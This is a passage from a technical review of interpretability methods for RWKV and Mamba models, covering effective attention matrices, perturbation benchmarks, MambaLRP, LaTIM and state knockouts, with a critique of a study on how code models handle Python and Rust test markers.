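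Jacopin interprets a negative weight as an inhibitory interaction between the receptance and the key. But in RWKV-6 the sign depends on an arbitrary choice in how the network's parameters represent a write. Flipping the sign of the matrices that produce one head's keys and values changes the sign of every key and value in that head, but not of their product, which the layer writes to the state. The model's outputs stay the same on every text, but every raw weight in the head's matrix changes sign. In the example, the weights become −0.81, −0.50, 0.50 and −0.50, so the ReLU removes tokens 1, 2 and 4 and gives token 3 the entire row.

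Two models that behave identically can thus have opposite effective attention maps under this treatment. Taking absolute values avoids the problem but hides whether two tokens pull the output in the same direction or partly cancel. A transformer doesn't have this ambiguity, because flipping the sign of its keys changes the softmax weights and therefore the output.

Dividing by the row sum can also exaggerate small weights. If the raw weights in a row are −5, −3 and 0.01, the result is 0, 0 and 1, which puts all the weight on a token that hardly matters. If no weight is positive, Jacopin sets the row to zero, though he reports that this did not happen in his experiments. Candle-mi gets the same effect by adding a tiny constant to the sum. Reporting how much of the absolute weight the ReLU discards would be useful. In the earlier example, it discards 0.50 out of 2.31, or 22 percent.

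Row normalisation also removes the difference between a row with large weights and one with small weights. Less is lost in RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, which already normalise each head's output. Zimerman and colleagues rescale the whole matrix at once, so their RWKV-4 images keep the differences between rows. They describe the RWKV maps as having distinct horizontal tiles, which may be partly because the gate scales each row by a different amount.

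### What each matrix leaves out

The raw weights reproduce the weighted sum exactly, but that sum is only one step in a layer, and the derivations differ in how many of the other steps they include.

| | Mamba (Zimerman and colleagues) | RWKV-4 (Zimerman and colleagues) | RWKV-6 (Jacopin, candle-mi) | RWKV-7 (candle-mi) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending of neighbouring tokens in the values | Included | Left out | Left out | Left out |
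| Gate | Included | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Normalisation of the output | Included for Mamba-2 | The layer has none | Left out | Left out |
| Size of the values | Left out | Left out | Left out | Left out |
| Special treatment of the current token | The layer has none | Included | Included in candle-mi only | Left out |

All the RWKV derivations use keys and receptances that already include token shift, but they treat each value as belonging to a single token. The value at token $i$ also contains part of the input from token $i-1$. In the RWKV-4 example, the weights on the three values were 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. If each value is an equal blend of its token and the one before it, the weights on the inputs become 0.375, 0.25 and 0.125, and the remaining 0.25 goes to whatever came before token 1. The current token's share therefore halves, from 0.25 to 0.125. Zimerman and colleagues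 leave token shift out for simplicity, although the matrix they use for Mamba's convolution would also work for it.

**Gate and normalisation.** In RWKV-6, neither of these moves information between tokens, so a researcher can include both without changing the raw weights. For one head, let $\bar v_i$ be the average of the entries of $v_i$, $\sigma_t$ the standard deviation of the head's output before normalisation, $\gamma$ the trained scale that the normalisation applies, $g_t$ the gate and $W_o$ the part of the output matrix that belongs to this head. The contribution of token $i$ is then

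$$c_{t,i} = \Big(g_t\odot\gamma\odot\frac{\tilde\alpha_{t,i}\,(v_i-\bar v_i)}{\sigma_t}\Big)W_o.$$

These vectors sum over all tokens and heads to the time-mixing output, apart from a term from the normalisation's trained offset, which belongs to no particular token. The length of $c_{t,i}$ measures a token's contribution better than the raw weight does, because it includes the size of the value and does not change when the keys and values both change sign. It still doesn't measure the effect of removing the token, since that would also change $\sigma_t$, which depends on all the tokens.

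**Size of the values.** A small weight on a large value can matter more than a large weight on a small one. Suppose that the four tokens in the RWKV-6 example have the values (1, 0), (0, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 1). Before normalisation, the head's output is

$$0.81\,(1,0) + 0.50\,(0,1) - 0.50\,(4,0) + 0.50\,(0,1) = (-1.19,\ 1.00).$$

Token 3 contributes (−2, 0), the largest in magnitude of any token. The map with negatives dropped assigns it zero weight, and using that map's weights would give a sum of (0.45, 0.55), which has the wrong sign in the first channel.

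RWKV-7 adds its bonus for the current token after normalising the head's output, so the sum that candle-mi unrolls excludes it. The diagonal of the matrix, which shows how much each token contributes to its own output, therefore misses part of that contribution. RWKV-6 adds its bonus before normalisation, so diagonals from the two versions are not directly comparable.

### Combining layers

Each matrix describes one layer with its inputs held fixed. To trace a model's output back to the input tokens, Ali and colleagues adapt attention rollout, a method from transformer research. For each layer, they average the Mamba matrices over all channels and add the identity matrix to account for the residual stream, which carries each token's vector forward unchanged. They then multiply the resulting matrices across layers.

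These steps are harder to justify for a linear RNN than for a transformer. Weights with opposite signs can cancel in the average even though they affect different channels. Adding the identity matrix also assumes that a raw weight of 1 contributes as much as the vector already in the residual stream. Transformer weights at least have a fixed scale, while the raw weights of a linear RNN can be any size.

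Rollout on RWKV would need an additional matrix in every layer to account for the token shift in channel mixing.

### The cost of a square matrix

An effective attention matrix has one row and one column per token, so its size grows with the square of the text length. The 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7 needs one matrix for each of its 768 heads. At 32 bits per number, these take 3.1 GB for a text of 1,000 tokens and 51.5 GB for 4,096, compared with 12.6 MB for the key-value state. The 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 would need more memory, 36.9 GB at 1,000 tokens, because it has a matrix for each of its 768 channels in each of 12 layers, or 9,216 in total. candle-mi also stores the zeros for later tokens, which make up almost half of each matrix.

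Computing the matrix also takes longer than running the model. For RWKV-7, candle-mi works backwards through the text separately from every token, which takes 499,500 steps per layer for 1,000 tokens, whereas the recurrence takes 1,000. For RWKV-6, it avoids this by using running totals of log-decay, but it still has to sum over the key channels for every pair of tokens.

Researchers often need only one row of the matrix. The last row, for example, shows which tokens contribute to the next-token prediction at the end of a text, and a program can compute it by starting from the last receptance and going backwards through the tokens once. For 1,000 tokens in RWKV-7, this takes 999 steps per layer. The row has 1,000 numbers per head, so the 768 rows for all heads and layers take about 3 MB. Candle-mi's function always builds the full matrix, so computing only the last row would require changing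 its outer loop.

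## How well effective attention explains model outputs

An effective attention matrix reproduces one weighted sum inside one layer, but researchers usually want to use it to show which words or image regions led the model to its final output. They test whether it does by removing parts of the input and seeing how the output changes.

### Removing inputs in order of importance

In a perturbation test, a researcher removes inputs in order of the map's scores, starting with the highest. If the scores are right, the model's performance should collapse early, whereas removing the lowest-scored inputs first should preserve it for as long as possible.

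Zimerman and colleagues ran both versions with a vision Mamba on the ImageNet validation images, masking between 10 and 90 percent of the pixels and measuring the area under the accuracy curve. They built maps in three ways: from the raw matrices, with attention rollout, and with a method they call attribution. Attribution multiplies each layer's matrix by a gradient that measures how strongly the layer's output affects the score of a chosen class, then drops negative entries and combines the layers as rollout does. The table compares matrices from Ali and colleagues' earlier derivation, which covers only the recurrence, with the fuller ones that also include the gate, activation and convolution.

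| Order of removal | Map | Mamba, recurrence only | Mamba, fuller matrix | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first (lower is better) | Raw | 17.27 | 13.26 | 20.69 |
| | Rollout | 18.81 | 12.83 | 20.59 |
| | Attribution | 16.62 | 11.35 | 15.35 |
| Least relevant first (higher is better) | Raw | 34.03 | 47.71 | 40.77 |
| | Rollout | 41.86 | 50.04 | 43.53 |
| | Attribution | 39.63 | 51.31 | 48.09 |

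The comparison between the two Mamba columns is sounder because the model is the same and only the map differs. Ali and colleagues warn against using these scores to call one model more explainable than another. Their Mamba maps often had lower areas than the transformer's in both orders, and they suspected that Mamba is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. That sensitivity can't explain the gain from the fuller matrix, because the fuller matrix lowers one area and raises the other.

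### Which parts of the layer the map needs

Zimerman and colleagues also compared the maps with hand-drawn outlines of the objects in ImageNet images. They measured the match by mean intersection over union (mIoU), the area two regions share divided by the area they cover together. With attribution, the fuller Mamba matrix scored 62.51 percent, against 54.24 percent for the earlier matrix and 60.63 percent for a transformer of similar size.

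This test measures whether a map looks right to people. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) calls this plausibility and distinguishes it from faithfulness to what the model did. The two can differ, as in an image from *MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) where a Chinese watermark influenced a vision Mamba's prediction. A faithful map of that prediction would include the watermark and score lower on this test as a result.

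Zimerman and colleagues then left components out of the matrix, without changing the model, and scored the maps again:

| Components in the matrix | mIoU |
|---|---|
| All | 62.51 |
| All except the activation (SiLU) | 62.41 |
| All except the gate | 55.78 |
| All except the convolution | 50.64 |
| Recurrence only | 53.19 |

The convolution matters most. Without it, the effective attention map scores worse than one built from the recurrence alone, so including the gate and activation helps only when the convolution is also included.

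That result counts against the RWKV matrices, because every RWKV derivation leaves token shift, RWKV's counterpart to the convolution, out of the values. The RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 matrices in candle-mi also leave out the gate, which puts them closest to the bottom row. Leaving out token shift may matter less than leaving out the convolution, since token shift reaches back only one token and the keys and receptances already include it, but results from a vision Mamba can't show whether it does.

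### Language models, and the one RWKV test

For text, Zimerman and colleagues ran two tests on Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters, using questions from the ARC-E benchmark. The activation test starts with a text containing only "unknown word" markers, restores the real tokens from most to least relevant, and tracks the probability of the correct answer. The pruning test replaces tokens with the marker, starting with the least relevant, and measures the mean squared error between the model's new scores and its original ones.

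According to the caption of the results table, lower is better for activation and higher is better for pruning, but an arrow in the header points up for activation. The caption has both directions backwards, since higher is better for activation and lower is better for pruning in *XAI for Transformers* (2022), the paper that the tests come from. Taken literally, the caption would also mean that the new method lost every comparison, although the text reports that it won.

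| Matrix behind the attribution | Activation (higher is better) | Pruning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence only | 0.915, 0.918 | 1.765, 1.239 |
| Fuller matrix | 0.934, 0.939 | 1.588, 1.082 |

The two figures in each cell are presumably for the smaller and larger model, though the column headings are garbled. The gains are about 2 percent for activation and 10 to 13 percent for pruning. The comparison doesn't include a random ordering, which can score well on activation. In *XAI for Transformers*, it reached 0.664 on a set of film reviews, compared with 0.908 for the best method.

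Zimerman and colleagues test RWKV in an appendix. They fine-tuned the last layers of RWKV, Mamba and BERT (a transformer) to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, then ran the same two tests. They report that the RWKV maps did about as well as those for Mamba and BERT, and that including RWKV's gate consistently improved them. They plot the results but give no numbers. Ali and colleagues avoided this kind of comparison across models on the same dataset, because the models' scores have different scales and respond differently to random changes in the prompt. The gate result is the most useful because it compares two maps of one model. The RWKV checkpoint that Zimerman and colleagues link to is a 430-million-parameter model named as version 2, but the equations they unroll are those of RWKV-4.

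### Long-range links and horizontal bands

Zimerman and colleagues also drew matrices for a 32-token prompt at a quarter, half and three quarters of the depth of Mamba, RWKV and Griffin (another gated linear RNN). In all three models, links between distant tokens (at most 31 apart in this prompt) are easier to see in the deeper layers, as Ali and colleagues had found for Mamba. RWKV-4's initial decay values already give the last layers slower channels than the first, so an untrained model might show some of the same trend.

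The RWKV matrices have horizontal bands, while Mamba's look more continuous. Zimerman and colleagues don't explain the difference. RWKV's gate scales each row, but that can't be the whole explanation, because their Mamba matrix includes a gate too.

RWKV-4's division by a running total may explain more of the banding. For example, in a channel with no decay and a bonus factor of 1, the first three tokens might have key weights of 1 and the fourth a key weight of 17. In row 3, each token gets a weight of 0.33. In row 4, the total jumps to 20 and the first three tokens drop to 0.05 each. They never recover, because the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens is fixed in RWKV-4. On a map, this looks like a horizontal edge across all the earlier columns. Mamba doesn't divide by a running total. Drawing the RWKV matrices without the gate would show how much of the banding comes from the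 gate and how much from the division. If the division is responsible, the bands should be weaker in RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, which don't have it.

### Is attention an explanation?

Researchers have raised the same doubts about attention weights for years. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that across a range of language tasks, the weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based importance scores, and very different weights could give equivalent predictions. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), they found these alternatives by shuffling the weights and by searching for weights as far as possible from the originals that kept the output similar. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the weights in trained text classifiers and concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance. Gradient-based rankings often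 predicted the effect of a change better than the size of the weight did.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the conclusion depends on the definition of explanation, and that a fair test must involve the whole model. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them, so their alternative weights might be ones that no trained model would produce. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) summarizes another part of the reply, which is that attention offers an explanation and the existence of others doesn't rule it out.

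The swapped-weights experiment is weaker evidence against explanations based on a matrix derived from a recurrence. A linear RNN has no attention weights to swap. Its effective weights follow from its keys, decays and receptances, which rules out many alternative matrices. In RWKV-4, for example, once tokens 1 and 2 are both in the past, no choice of keys could make token 1 outweigh token 2 in one row of a channel's matrix and token 2 outweigh token 1 in a later row.

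Different sets of weights can still produce the same output. Suppose three tokens have the values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). Weights of 1, 1 and 0 give the output (1, 1), and so do weights of 0, 0 and 1. An RWKV-6 or RWKV-7 head has 64 value channels, so for any text longer than 64 tokens, other rows of weights would always give exactly the same head output. Transformers have this problem too, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists a correction for it among the proposed fixes. In RWKV-6, the sign of the weights is also ambiguous, because negating a head's keys and values together negates its weights but leaves its output unchanged.

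The derivation also treats the decays as constants, although in RWKV-6 and RWKV-7 they depend on the text. Suppose a full stop triggers a decay near 0 and clears most of a head's state. The full stop may have a tiny weight in later rows because it wrote almost nothing to the state. Yet without it, later tokens could still read what came before, and the answer might change completely. The map shows low weights on the earlier tokens but not which token caused them. This objection is weaker for transformers because a token can take weight away from others through the softmax only at the position doing the reading, and it can't delete their keys and values from the cache.

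### MambaLRP: passing the output score backwards

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues adapt layer-wise relevance propagation instead of using attention matrices. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the model's output score and divides it among the inputs, layer by layer, while keeping the total constant. The simplest version multiplies each input by its gradient. In Mamba, this fails to preserve the total at the SiLU activation, the recurrence, and the gate.

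Gradient times input gives too large a total at the gate, because the gate multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If $y=x^2$, for example, the gradient times the input is $2x\cdot x = 2y$, twice the score to be distributed. MambaLRP treats half of the product as a constant, which brings the total back to $y$. It also treats the sigmoid part of the activation and the decay, write and read parameters of the recurrence as constants. After these changes, a single forward and backward pass gives the scores.

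The perturbation test measures the model's score for its predicted class instead of accuracy. The result is the area under the score curve when the least relevant inputs are removed first, minus the area when the most relevant are removed first, so higher is better.

| Method | Film reviews (SST-2), Mamba 2.8B | ImageNet, vision Mamba |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.007 | −0.001 |
| Gradient times input | −0.043 | −0.018 |
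| Rollout, recurrence-only matrices | 0.452 | 2.427 |
| Attribution, recurrence-only matrices | 0.341 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP clearly outperforms attribution with the older matrices, scoring 1.76 times as high on ImageNet. Subtracting the areas in the same way for Zimerman and colleagues' results gives 39.96 for the fuller matrix and 23.01 for the older one, a ratio of 1.74. One test measures accuracy and the other measures class scores, so the similar ratios don't show that MambaLRP and the fuller matrix are equally good. But MambaLRP's lead over attention-based maps may be much smaller than it appears from the table.

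An ablation in the same paper is relevant to the objection about decay. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues stopped treating the recurrence parameters as constants, the score fell from 1.978 to 0.577 on film reviews and from 4.715 to 0.144 on ImageNet, a larger drop than any other change caused. Letting gradients flow through the decays is therefore a poor way to credit a token for what it erases. The erasing could still matter, though, because the low scores may only show that the gradients are noisy.

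MambaLRP also shows long-range links better than a 32-token picture does. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used it on 127 texts of up to 8,192 tokens to find the ten tokens most relevant to each word that a 130-million-parameter Mamba generated. Most were among the last few tokens, but some came from across the whole text.

### LaTIM: a vector for each pair of tokens

In *LaTIM*, Pitorro and Treviso (2025) still score pairs of tokens, but they replace the single weight with a vector, the part of a layer's output at one token that comes from another. They use the vector's length as the score, so the size of the values counts. They also tried two other ways of turning the vector into a score, one of which traces contributions through all the layers to the final prediction.

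Mamba's output cannot be split exactly into contributions from each token, because the convolution mixes several tokens before SiLU is applied, and SiLU of a sum is not the sum of the SiLUs. Pitorro and Treviso apply SiLU to each part separately, which makes the split approximate. To test whether the error matters, they continued training a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 with the activation removed, which makes the split exact. Its translation quality and its agreement with known word alignments hardly changed.

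They tested the maps on tasks where the right answer is known. In one, 13-million-parameter models repeat a string of 50 tokens, so each copied token should draw on its original or an immediate neighbour. Average precision measures how well a map ranks the expected pairs above the rest, with 1 as a perfect score:

| Method | Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence-only matrix | 0.36 | 0.49 |
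| MambaLRP | 0.22 | Not defined |
| LaTIM, vector length | 0.41 | 0.86 |

One test compared the maps with hand-made word alignments for German-to-English translation, using an error rate where lower is better. For the 130-million-parameter Mamba, LaTIM's vector length scored 0.46, MambaLRP 0.50 and the older matrix 0.84. The LaTIM and older-matrix figures come from whichever layer did best, which makes both methods look better. MambaLRP combines all the layers, and the version of LaTIM that also combines them did worse, at 0.68.

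The two papers rank MambaLRP very differently, partly because they test different things. Checking whether a map matches an expected pattern tests its plausibility. If a model copied a token by relaying it through a neighbour in an earlier layer, a faithful map would miss the expected diagonal. MambaLRP also traces an output back to the input tokens, so it is poorly suited to a comparison with single-layer maps at the layer where copying happens.

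### What carries over to RWKV-6 and RWKV-7

MambaLRP and LaTIM were built and tested on Mamba, and the IMDB test used a version of RWKV older than RWKV-5. These results don't show how well a map of RWKV-6 or RWKV-7 predicts the effect of removing a token.

LaTIM's idea should be easier to apply to RWKV than to Mamba, because RWKV has no activation between token shift and the value. In RWKV-5, the value at token $j$ is $W_v(\mu_v\odot x_j + (1-\mu_v)\odot x_{j-1})$, which splits exactly into one part for each token. The input at token $j$ then contributes

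$$\tilde\alpha_{t,j}\,W_v(\mu_v\odot x_j) + \tilde\alpha_{t,j+1}\,W_v\big((1-\mu_v)\odot x_j\big)$$

to a head's output at a later token $t$, before normalisation and the gate. This puts back the blending that the existing RWKV matrices leave out. RWKV-6 would need its mixing weights held constant, as the derivation already does with its decays. RWKV-7 would need an extra term for the first layer's values. Pitorro and Treviso name DeltaNet, whose erasure rule RWKV-7 extends, as a model to which LaTIM could apply, but they didn't try it.

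A perturbation test on these versions would need a random ordering as a baseline, and separate scores for maps that drop negative weights and maps that keep their magnitude. Replacing a token in the text changes not only its write to the state but also the decay at that position and, through token shift, the next token's key and value. A map could therefore do badly on the test even if it perfectly described how the model reads the state. This is a reason to cancel the write inside the state instead of changing the text.

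## Blocking or scaling what one token writes to the state

To change one token's write without changing the text, a program steps into the recurrence. At a chosen token, it replaces the normal RWKV-6 update with

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_t) + c\,v_t^{\top}k_t,$$

where $c$ is the write-scaling factor, and $c=0$ gives a state knockout. Candle-mi lets the researcher choose the tokens and the layers, and applies the change in every layer by default. One factor covers all the chosen tokens and all the heads of a layer.

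### What changes in the sum

Each token has one term in the unrolled sum, and $c$ multiplies that term wherever a later token reads it. If the program leaves the layers below alone, the layer's keys, decays and receptances stay as they were, so for a token $m$ and any later token $t$ the raw weight becomes exactly

$$\tilde\alpha'_{t,m} = c\,\tilde\alpha_{t,m}.$$

Scaling what token $m$ writes to the state scales the entries below the diagonal in column $m$ of the effective attention matrix. The diagonal entry does not change because RWKV-6 reads the state before writing to it.

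In the earlier four-token example, the raw weights at token 4 were 0.81, 0.50, −0.50 and 0.50, and the head's output before normalisation was (−1.19, 1.00). Token 3 contributed (−2, 0) to that output. Blocking token 3's write changes the output to (0.81, 1.00), and doubling the write changes it to (−3.19, 1.00). The map that drops negative weights gave token 3 a weight of zero, yet blocking its write changes the output more than blocking any other token's.

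Attention knockout in a transformer is more selective. It adds minus infinity to the attention score between two tokens before the softmax, so the later token gives zero weight to the earlier one, but other tokens can still attend to the earlier one. The softmax redistributes the lost weight among the remaining tokens, so removing the first of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves 0.6 and 0.4. A state knockout instead keeps a token's write from reaching any later token. The other tokens keep their raw weights, but the layer then normalises each head's output, which rescales their contributions.

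The candle-mi library computes the effective attention matrix from the layer's keys, decays and receptances without accounting for the intervention, so a matrix captured during a knockout still shows the token's original weights in that layer. When a knockout and a write scaling target the same layer, the code drops the scaling for every token in that layer. An earlier version's documentation describes a narrower rule, in which the knockout overrides the scaling only at tokens where both apply.

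### Cutting a single link

The unrolled sum also offers a way to cut one link in a linear RNN. Token $t$ reads the state as usual, and the program then subtracts the term that came from token $m$:

$$o'_t = o_t - \tilde\alpha_{t,m}\,v_m.$$

It does this in each head, before normalisation, and does not change the state. In the four-token example, cutting the link from token 3 to token 4 gives (0.81, 1.00), the same output as the knockout, but token 5 can still read what token 3 wrote.

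The subtraction needs the raw weight, but candle-mi's effective attention hook returns only the rescaled weights and can't change the computation, so a researcher would have to add this operation to the library's code.

Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, tried the subtraction on the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba. In copying and factual recall tasks, the model could often still refer to the blocked token. They attribute this to Mamba's convolution, which reaches back three tokens, so the next three tokens also write part of the blocked token to the state. The activation function after the convolution makes it hard to calculate how much those tokens write. The researchers instead replaced the blocked token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of ordinary text, which blocks the token from all later ones. They note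 that the tokens in between then lose the information too, so the experiment can't isolate what the final token reads directly.

Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) dispute that single links between tokens are too hard to cut. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, they set individual entries of the derived attention matrix to zero in Mamba and Mamba-2. They report that this reproduces patterns known from transformers, such as a lower probability of the right answer when the links from the sentence's subject to the last token are cut.

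The two results are compatible. Endy and colleagues cut links in nine consecutive layers at a time and looked for a fall in probability, which can happen even if some information gets past the cut. A fall is evidence that the links carried something useful. If the probability stays the same, either the links didn't matter or the information that got past the cut made up for their loss.

Token shift causes the same kind of leak in RWKV, but it is easier to calculate because it involves only one neighbour and no activation function. A program could compute token $m+1$'s write twice, once normally and once with an average vector in place of token $m$'s input, and subtract the difference from what token $t$ reads.

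### Paths that a knockout leaves open

According to the candle-mi documentation, a knockout makes a token invisible to all future positions. The code leaves several paths open, and more of them in RWKV-7:

| Effect of the knocked-out token | RWKV-6 | RWKV-7 |
|---|---|---|
| Token shift carries its input to the next token | Continues | Continues |
| Layers outside the chosen set write it to their states | Continues | Continues |
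| Its decay shrinks older content | Continues | Continues |
| Its erasure step removes older content | Does not exist | Continues |
| Later layers reuse its first-layer value | Does not exist | Continues |
| Its own output from the layer | Unchanged | Changes, except for a separate bonus term |

Token shift lets some of the blocked token's information reach the state even when the knockout covers every layer, because the next token writes part of it under its own key. Knocking out the next token as well blocks this path but also removes that token's own content.

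Because the token's decay also continues, the experiment measures what the token stored and leaves out what it made the layer forget.

This is a larger problem in RWKV-7. Suppose a state holds the value 10 under some key, and a later token replaces it with 4, with full erasure, no decay and the same key for erasing and writing. A lookup then normally returns 4. Candle-mi's knockout skips the write but still erases, so the lookup returns 0. If it also skipped the erasure, the lookup would return 10.

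A large effect from candle-mi's version could therefore come from losing the old value or from not storing the new one. Skipping the whole update shows more directly what the model would do if the token had left the state alone. Scaling the write has the same problem, because a factor of 2 stores 8 but still erases the old value only once.

Cancelling the first layer's write to the state in RWKV-7 doesn't change the value that layer computed, so later layers still blend that value into their own writes.

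### Test markers in RWKV-6 and six transformers

Jacopin applied both operations to a 1.6-billion-parameter RWKV-6 to help explain how language models handle software tests. His main study compares two ways of placing tests in a program. Python programmers can put tests inside the description of the function being tested, with the marker `>>>` before each one. Rust programmers usually put them in a separate block and mark each one with the attribute `#[test]`.

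When his prompts contained tests, most commercial models reproduced the Python tests in their answers, but several left out the Rust tests. For example, Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 wrote working Rust code but omitted all 28 tests.

To look for a cause, he ran 10 Python and 10 Rust samples through seven open models. He measured attention from the test markers to the function signature's tokens, using effective attention for RWKV-6. He then ran knockouts on five of the models and measured the KL divergence from the normal output. The table converts his transformer divergences from percentages.

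| Model | Attention, Python | Attention, Rust | Layer | KL, Python | KL, Rust | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 9.08% | 2.59% | 16 | 0.0676 | 0.00004 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 8.47% | 3.05% | 14 | 1.537 | 0.0019 | 0 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 7.19% | 2.41% | 23 | 0.0004 | 0.0281 | 0 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 5.23% | 1.20% | 24 | 0.0146 | 0.00013 | 4 |
| RWKV-6 1.6B | 6.43% | 2.17% | 14 | 0.000362 | 0.000177 | 14 |
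| Phi-3-mini | 17.30% | 14.03% | 14 | Not tested | Not tested | |
| Code-LLaMA-7B | 9.71% | 12.23% | 26 | Not tested | Not tested | |

In the first five models, Python markers gave the function 2.8 to 4.4 times as much attention as Rust markers did. RWKV-6 had the smallest p-value of the seven, $6.8\times10^{-8}$, and the difference was significant at the 0.05 level in 23 of its 24 layers. The difference was not significant in the last two models.

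For RWKV-6, the knockout cancelled the markers' writes at layer 14, the layer with the largest attention gap. The divergence was about twice as large for Python as for Rust (p = 0.060), which Jacopin calls marginally significant. Jacopin also reports that the strongest knockout effect was at layer 2 (p = 0.018).

He then scaled the markers' writes at layer 14 by six factors from 0 to 9. Python markers gave the larger divergence at every factor, and the difference was significant at three of the six. Raising the factor from 0.5 to 9 increased the Python divergence 13-fold.

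Jacopin concludes that keeping tests next to the code binds the two more strongly in both RNNs and transformers, and that his advice to do so should therefore still apply if the architecture changes.

### How far the RWKV-6 result supports that reading

The measured effects are very small. For a model split evenly between two next tokens, a divergence of 0.000362 corresponds to a shift from 50 to about 51.3 percent, and 0.000177 to about 50.9 percent. In StarCoder2, where the pattern is reversed, Jacopin treats a Python divergence of 0.0004 as negligible, though it is slightly larger than the stronger RWKV-6 effect of 0.000362.

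The attention figures measure what a marker reads from the function tokens before it, which is the marker's row in the effective attention matrix. The knockout instead blocks what later tokens read from the marker, which is its column. At each token, RWKV-6 reads from the state before writing to it, so cancelling a marker's write at layer 14 does not change the marker's own read, which is what differed between the languages.

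For the transformers, Jacopin describes removing attention from the markers to the function tokens, which does match the measured link. The RWKV-6 equivalent would be to subtract the function tokens' terms from what each marker reads, as in the single-link method.

Searching across layers weakens the evidence from layer 2's p-value of 0.018. If Jacopin tested all 24 layers and the tests were independent, at least one p-value that low would appear by chance about 35 percent of the time. Nearby layers tend to behave alike, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is still too high for the layer 2 result to be strong evidence by itself. The layer 14 result doesn't have this problem, because he chose that layer for its attention gap, not its knockout effect. With only ten samples per language, though, the test could easily miss a real twofold difference. The attention gap is far too consistent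 to be a result of searching over layers.

Distance could explain most of that gap. RWKV-6's weights shrink as decay accumulates, and a `>>>` marker sits just below the function's signature, while `#[test]` comes after the whole implementation. With a decay factor of 0.99 in every channel, moving the function 108 tokens further away cuts its raw weights by a factor of 2.96, the same ratio that Jacopin measured. In a longer text, more earlier tokens also share the row.

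Jacopin includes this distance in his explanation, since his advice is about where to put tests. But if distance is the whole cause, an ordinary comment just below the signature would also attend to the function more than a comment further down would, and the gap would not be specific to tests. Measuring attention from ordinary comments in the same positions would test this.

The write scaling adds less evidence than Jacopin's description of it as an independent confirmation of the knockout suggests. Both experiments change the same writes in the same layer, and one of the six scaling factors is 0, which is the same as the knockout.

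The size of the response also needs a different explanation. Jacopin attributes the 13-fold rise to the state being an unbounded accumulator, which makes the effect proportional instead of saturating. But raising the factor from 0.5 to 9 makes the change to the write 16 times larger, from removing half a write to adding eight. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, which would give a 256-fold rise.

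Normalisation probably accounts for much of the shortfall. A very large write can turn a head's output towards one token's value, but normalisation stops that output from growing without limit. Suppose the marker's contribution is half as long as everything else the head reads and at right angles to it. After normalisation, a factor of 9 moves the output about 4 times as far as a factor of 0.5 does, which corresponds to about 16 times the divergence. A large factor also shrinks the share of every other token in the head, so it partly knocks them out.

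Even the largest factor had a modest effect. If halving the write changes the output no more than removing it does, the Python divergence at a factor of 9 is at most 0.0047, which is like raising the probability of one of two equally likely tokens from 50 to about 55 percent.

The transformer results don't show a reliable link between attention and causal effect either. In StarCoder2, Python markers gave the function three times as much attention, but the knockout had a larger effect for Rust. In all four transformers, the attention and knockout figures come from different layers, and Jacopin picked the knockout layer that gave the greatest contrast between the languages. The very large ratios also depend on Rust divergences close to zero, such as Qwen-7B's 0.00004.

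Jacopin ran no knockout test on Phi-3-mini and Code-LLaMA, the two models without a significant attention gap. They would have been the most useful controls, since a gap in their knockout results would mean that something other than the attention gap produces it. He nevertheless writes in two places that his knockout method held across all seven architectures.

Jacopin also claims that a knockout predicts which models respond to scaling. To test this on generated code, he increased the attention from Rust markers to function tokens in the four transformers and counted how often their output preserved the tests. With five prompts per model, the count rose from 0 to 2 for Qwen-3B and from 1 to 2 for Qwen-7B, but stayed at 0 for StarCoder2 and CodeGemma. CodeGemma doesn't fit the claim, because its knockout showed the same strong preference for Python as Qwen's. When he repeated the Qwen-3B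 test with 50 prompts, the count rose from 7 to 10 (p = 0.30).

RWKV-6 had no such test because, as he notes, a model of its size can't write meaningful code. It is therefore unmeasured whether its small shifts in probability are connected to whether a model keeps the tests.

### Jacopin's own qualifications

An appendix to the same paper tests placement separately from language. Jacopin gave five models the same Python tests either inside the function descriptions, in a separate class at the bottom of the file, or in a second file, with 50 runs of each layout. Mistral Medium and three Claude models reproduced every test in every layout. Placement affected only RNJ-1, a small model that runs on a personal computer, which normally kept 47 percent of the inline tests and none of the others.

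Claude Opus 4.5, which had dropped all 28 Rust tests, kept all 26 test methods in both of the separated Python layouts. Jacopin therefore reads the omissions as specific to Rust's test syntax in that model. He accepts that this result directly supports a reviewer's alternative explanation, that models learn different habits for continuing each kind of test. He limits his advice about placement to weaker models and to languages where the problem appears.

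A comparison within the language Zig, in a second appendix, points the other way. Claude Sonnet 4 kept all 22 tests when they were in the same file as the code and none when the test file imported the code, but each condition had only one run. He also leaves open whether patterns in models of 1.6 to 7 billion parameters hold in much larger ones.

These checks cover what the models write. The attention, knockout and scaling experiments still compare Python with Rust, so the difference in RWKV-6 could come from the language, the marker, its position or the number of tokens it splits into. Repeating them with the three Python layouts would hold the language constant. The knockout and scaling runs took about 15 minutes per model and intervention on a single consumer graphics card, so this would take little compute.

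## Adding to, replacing or training the state

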